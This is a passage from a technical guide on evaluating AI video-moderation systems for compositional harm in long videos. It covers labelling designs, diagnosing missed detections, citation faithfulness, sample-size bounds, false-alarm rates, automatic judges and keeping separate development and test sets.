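Even if the two ratings always matched, a system's score would depend on whether it was measured on clips or trailers. If every trailer were harmful because of exactly one clip, about 10% of the clips would be harmful. A system that never flagged anything would then label about 90% of the clips correctly but none of the trailers.

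A developer can't reliably label a test video by labelling its clips and using the highest label. Like the maximum of frame scores, that label misses compositional harm, and one mistake can mark a harmless video as harmful. If raters wrongly mark 5% of harmless clips as harmful, and their errors are independent, a harmless trailer with ten clips has about a 40% chance of being labelled harmful.

Separate groups of people have to judge the parts and the whole, as Wang and colleagues arranged for short videos of compositional harm. An hour-long video needs a third group, who watch only the decisive scenes joined together.

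| Single scenes | Scenes joined | Whole hour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Compositional harm |
| At least one harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Sparse harm |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless, because the rest of the hour changes the meaning |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful, but the decisive scenes are incomplete |

No rater should judge the same event in two forms, because a rater who has seen the whole tour will recognise what the keypad is for. The developer should also mix scenes from different events, so that raters can't piece an event together. If raters disagree, the developer should record the disagreement instead of forcing a label.

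All versions of an event, including the twin, must stay on the same side of the split between development and test data. Otherwise a system could recognise the keypad in the test because it appeared in training. *VidHarm* keeps the clips from each trailer together in the same way.

### Finding the first wrong answer

When a system misses a harmful video, the developer can find the fault in five steps:

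1. Run the whole video, and record the verdict and which frames and sound the model received.
2. Supply only the decisive scenes, in order, and ask for the verdict again. If the system now succeeds, sampling or length was at fault.
3. Ask for a neutral description of each scene. If the description leaves out the keypad, try a single full-resolution frame. If that works, the system probably lost the keypad when it reduced or merged the visual tokens.
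4. Supply correct descriptions and ask what the scenes convey or make possible together.
5. Supply the correct relation and the written policy, and ask for the decision. For an assistant, this step uses the user's request.

The first question the model answers wrong shows which step failed. Each question needs a new session, because a description written earlier in the conversation can help the model with later questions. Giving the model the correct answer to the previous step keeps one mistake from causing the next.

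The table shows how this could work for the harmful shop tour. The three systems and all the results are invented. Each number is how many of ten runs gave the right answer.

| Test | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hour, verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four scenes only, verdict | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Description of each scene | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| What the scenes make possible together | 9 | 1 | 9 |
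| Decision, with the relation supplied | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| **Where it failed** | Sampling or length | Connecting the scenes | Deciding |

More frames would not help System 2. It needs training on how scenes combine, or a separate step that spells out how they relate. System 3 identifies the plan but doesn't treat it as a violation, so the developer should look at the policy's wording and the model's safety training.

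If the log shows that System 1 received no frame from the shift change, the developer can test whether that caused the failure by adding one frame from that scene to the original set and running the hour again. If the system now flags the video in eight of ten runs, the missing frame was the problem. If it still flags the video in only one run in ten, the surrounding footage may be distracting the model, or the model may need more than one frame of the scene.

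The effects of sampling and video length are easy to confuse. In *Where to Look Matters*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 questions from the long-video benchmark *CG-Bench* (2024). The model answered 53.5% correctly when given the full videos and 68.4% when given only the decisive passages. Its clue recovery rate, a *CG-Bench* measure equal to the first figure divided by the second and capped at 100%, was 78%.

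The researchers attribute the gap to distraction, because the short passages contain far fewer frames. But the passages were also sampled more densely. All the full videos reached the cap of 1,024 frames. In the paper's example, a 3,409-second video gets one frame every 3.3 seconds, so a 10-second clue gets about three frames. The same clue shown alone, at two frames per second, gets 20. A fairer test of distraction would give the model only the three clue frames it had received with the full video.

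The developer should repeat the steps on the harmless twin, where the correct relation is a list of things to repair. Step 4 also implies that the scenes are related, so some trials should use unrelated scenes, where the correct answer is that they make nothing possible together.

Across a test set, the developer can count how many missed videos failed first at each step. Fixing the most common fault may recover fewer videos than were counted. If 25 of 40 missed videos failed first at sampling, some of those 25 may still fail at connecting the scenes after the developer fixes sampling.

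### Checking that a correct flag rests on the cited scenes

A system can also be right for the wrong reason. If it flags the tour and cites the four scenes, the developer can cut them out and see whether the flag disappears. Shu and colleagues built a measure called ReGAP on this idea. For each item, they compute

$$c = \operatorname{logit}(\bar{p}_{\text{random}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{cited}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

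where $p_{\text{cited}}$ is the model's probability for its original answer after they delete the passage it cited, and $\bar{p}_{\text{random}}$ is the average probability after they delete random passages of the same length. They average $c$ over the test and divide by the model's usual confidence, measured as the average size of $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ on the full videos.

If the probability of "harmful" stays at 0.9 after random cuts but falls to 0.5 without the cited scenes, $c$ is 2.2. ReGAP is then 1 for a model that is usually 90% confident. A ReGAP near 0 means the cited scenes mattered no more than any others.

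On ReliaNeedle, nine of ten models trained to cite their evidence relied on it less than the models they were built from. One of them, Video-Thinker, scored −0.01. Timestamps in a moderator's report are therefore weak evidence that the system used the scenes they mark. For compositional harm, the developer should also retest the video with one scene removed at a time. If the system still flags a tour without the narrator's last line, it is probably flagging the doors and keypads.

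### How many videos are enough

A test without a single miss doesn't prove that the system never misses. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no misses in 100 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, or about 1% if it finds none in 300.

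The usual formula for error bars, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, fails badly here. With no misses, it gives a margin of zero. With 5 misses in 100, it gives a range of 0.7% to 9.3%, while an exact calculation gives 1.6% to 11.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Six versions of one event also aren't six independent cases. A system that can't recognise the keypad will probably miss it in all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating standard errors by cluster, which here means by event. For planning, the design effect from survey sampling gives a quick estimate, cited in *GYROval* (2026):

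$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of versions per event and $\rho$ is how strongly their results correlate. With six versions and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 4, so the 360 harmful videos provide about as much information as 90 independent ones. If the system misses none of them, the correlation can't be estimated from the results. The cautious choice is then to count the 60 events rather than the 360 videos, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from about 1% to about 5%.

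Reusing events makes comparisons between versions more precise. Suppose a system catches 48 of the 60 events in the five-minute version and 36 in the hour-long version with the same spacing, including 15 caught only in the short version and 3 only in the long one. If length made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for studying several factors at once. These models can estimate how difficult each item is and separate the sources of variation.

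### Comparing systems at the same false-alarm rate

A system can raise its recall by flagging more videos. Suppose one system catches 80% of harmful videos and flags 10% of harmless ones, while another catches 65% and flags 1%. If the developer raises the first system's threshold until it also flags only 1% of harmless videos, its recall might fall to 50%, below the second system's 65%. Reports should therefore give recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, chosen based on how many flags the reviewers can handle.

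Setting that threshold takes many harmless videos. In their study of frame order, Cao and colleagues set theirs at 0.45 so that 5% of 30 harmless clips would exceed it. When they resampled those 30 clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. With a target of 1%, the threshold would depend on only the three highest scores, even with 300 harmless videos.

For long video, the developer should report false alarms per hour as well, because a rate per video does not account for how long the videos are. If false alarms occur independently, a test with none in $T$ hours gives an upper bound of about $3/T$ per hour. Showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours of harmless video with no false alarms. The footage should come from many channels, since 300 hours from one quiet shop would be weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on boxing or street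 interviews.

### When a model marks the answers

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to score, but explanations and an assistant's answers usually need a judge. Liu and colleagues compared automatic judges with people on 1,132 answers from *Video-SafetyBench*. At least three people rated each answer, and the majority decided its label.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Safe answers judged harmful | Harmful answers judged safe |
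|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 76.5% | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| Beaver-Dam | 69.6% | 9.1% | 51.5% |
| HarmBench | 77.1% | 2.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5% | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with RJScore | 91.0% | 12.3% | 5.8% |

Agreement with people is, by itself, a poor guide to choosing a judge. Keyword rules and HarmBench agree with people about equally often, but the rules would make a safe model look dangerous, while HarmBench would miss almost half of the harmful answers.

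RJScore, the best of these measures, uses the judge's uncertainty. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the measure takes the raw score $l_k$ that the judge model gives to each possible rating $k$, turns these into probabilities and calculates the expected rating:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{l_j}}, \qquad \text{RJScore} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

An answer counts as harmful if its score exceeds 2.85. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 for ratings 1 to 5 give a score of 2.90, so the answer counts as harmful. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 give 2.75, which counts as safe. The most likely rating is 3 in both cases, so a judge that reported only that rating would treat them alike.

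Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the answers into five groups, picked the threshold that worked best on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. A different judge model or rating prompt would need a new threshold.

Even with 91% agreement, the judge's errors can account for most of the harm reported for a safe model. At the error rates in the table, a model that gave no harmful answers would have a reported rate of 12.3%, and one with a true rate of 9% would have about 20%. But the error rates vary between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported rate on openly harmful questions was 7.8%, below the 12.3% expected from judge errors alone, probably because the judge seldom mistakes a plain refusal for harm. The developer should therefore have people check a sample of answers from the system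 under test.

People and judges in this comparison rated a question together with its answer. That isn't enough for the shop tour, because "The back entrance is unguarded from 31:00" looks harmless unless the judge also knows what the video shows and what the user could do with the answer. The judge should also get the list of decisive scenes and the correct relation between them.

### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

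Generated test videos carry a further risk, because a video generator produces a different clip each time it runs on the same text. When Cao and colleagues selected the text and scored it on the same generated clips, 46.7% of the clips passed the frame-by-frame check despite being harmful as a whole. On new clips, the share was 7.5%. The two figures come from 60 and 123 test concepts, so they aren't a perfect comparison, but chance can explain most of the gap. If each clip has probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

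$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p$ at 7.5%, this is 37% for 6 clips and 64% for 13. If a study reports only the best clip's score, that score partly reflects luck.

The same mistake can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 harmful videos, and each prompt has a true recall of 60%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will appear to catch about 73% of the videos. The developer should choose prompts, thresholds and frame counts on one set of events and measure recall once on another. If the test uses generated clips, none of the clips used to make those choices should appear in the second set.

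According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced an evaluation programme in July that keeps its test data hidden from model developers, so the data can't end up in their training sets. A company can do something similar by having a separate team hold the final test events. Once the developers have used the step-by-step diagnosis on a missed video, that event belongs in the development set, and the team needs to replace it in the test set.
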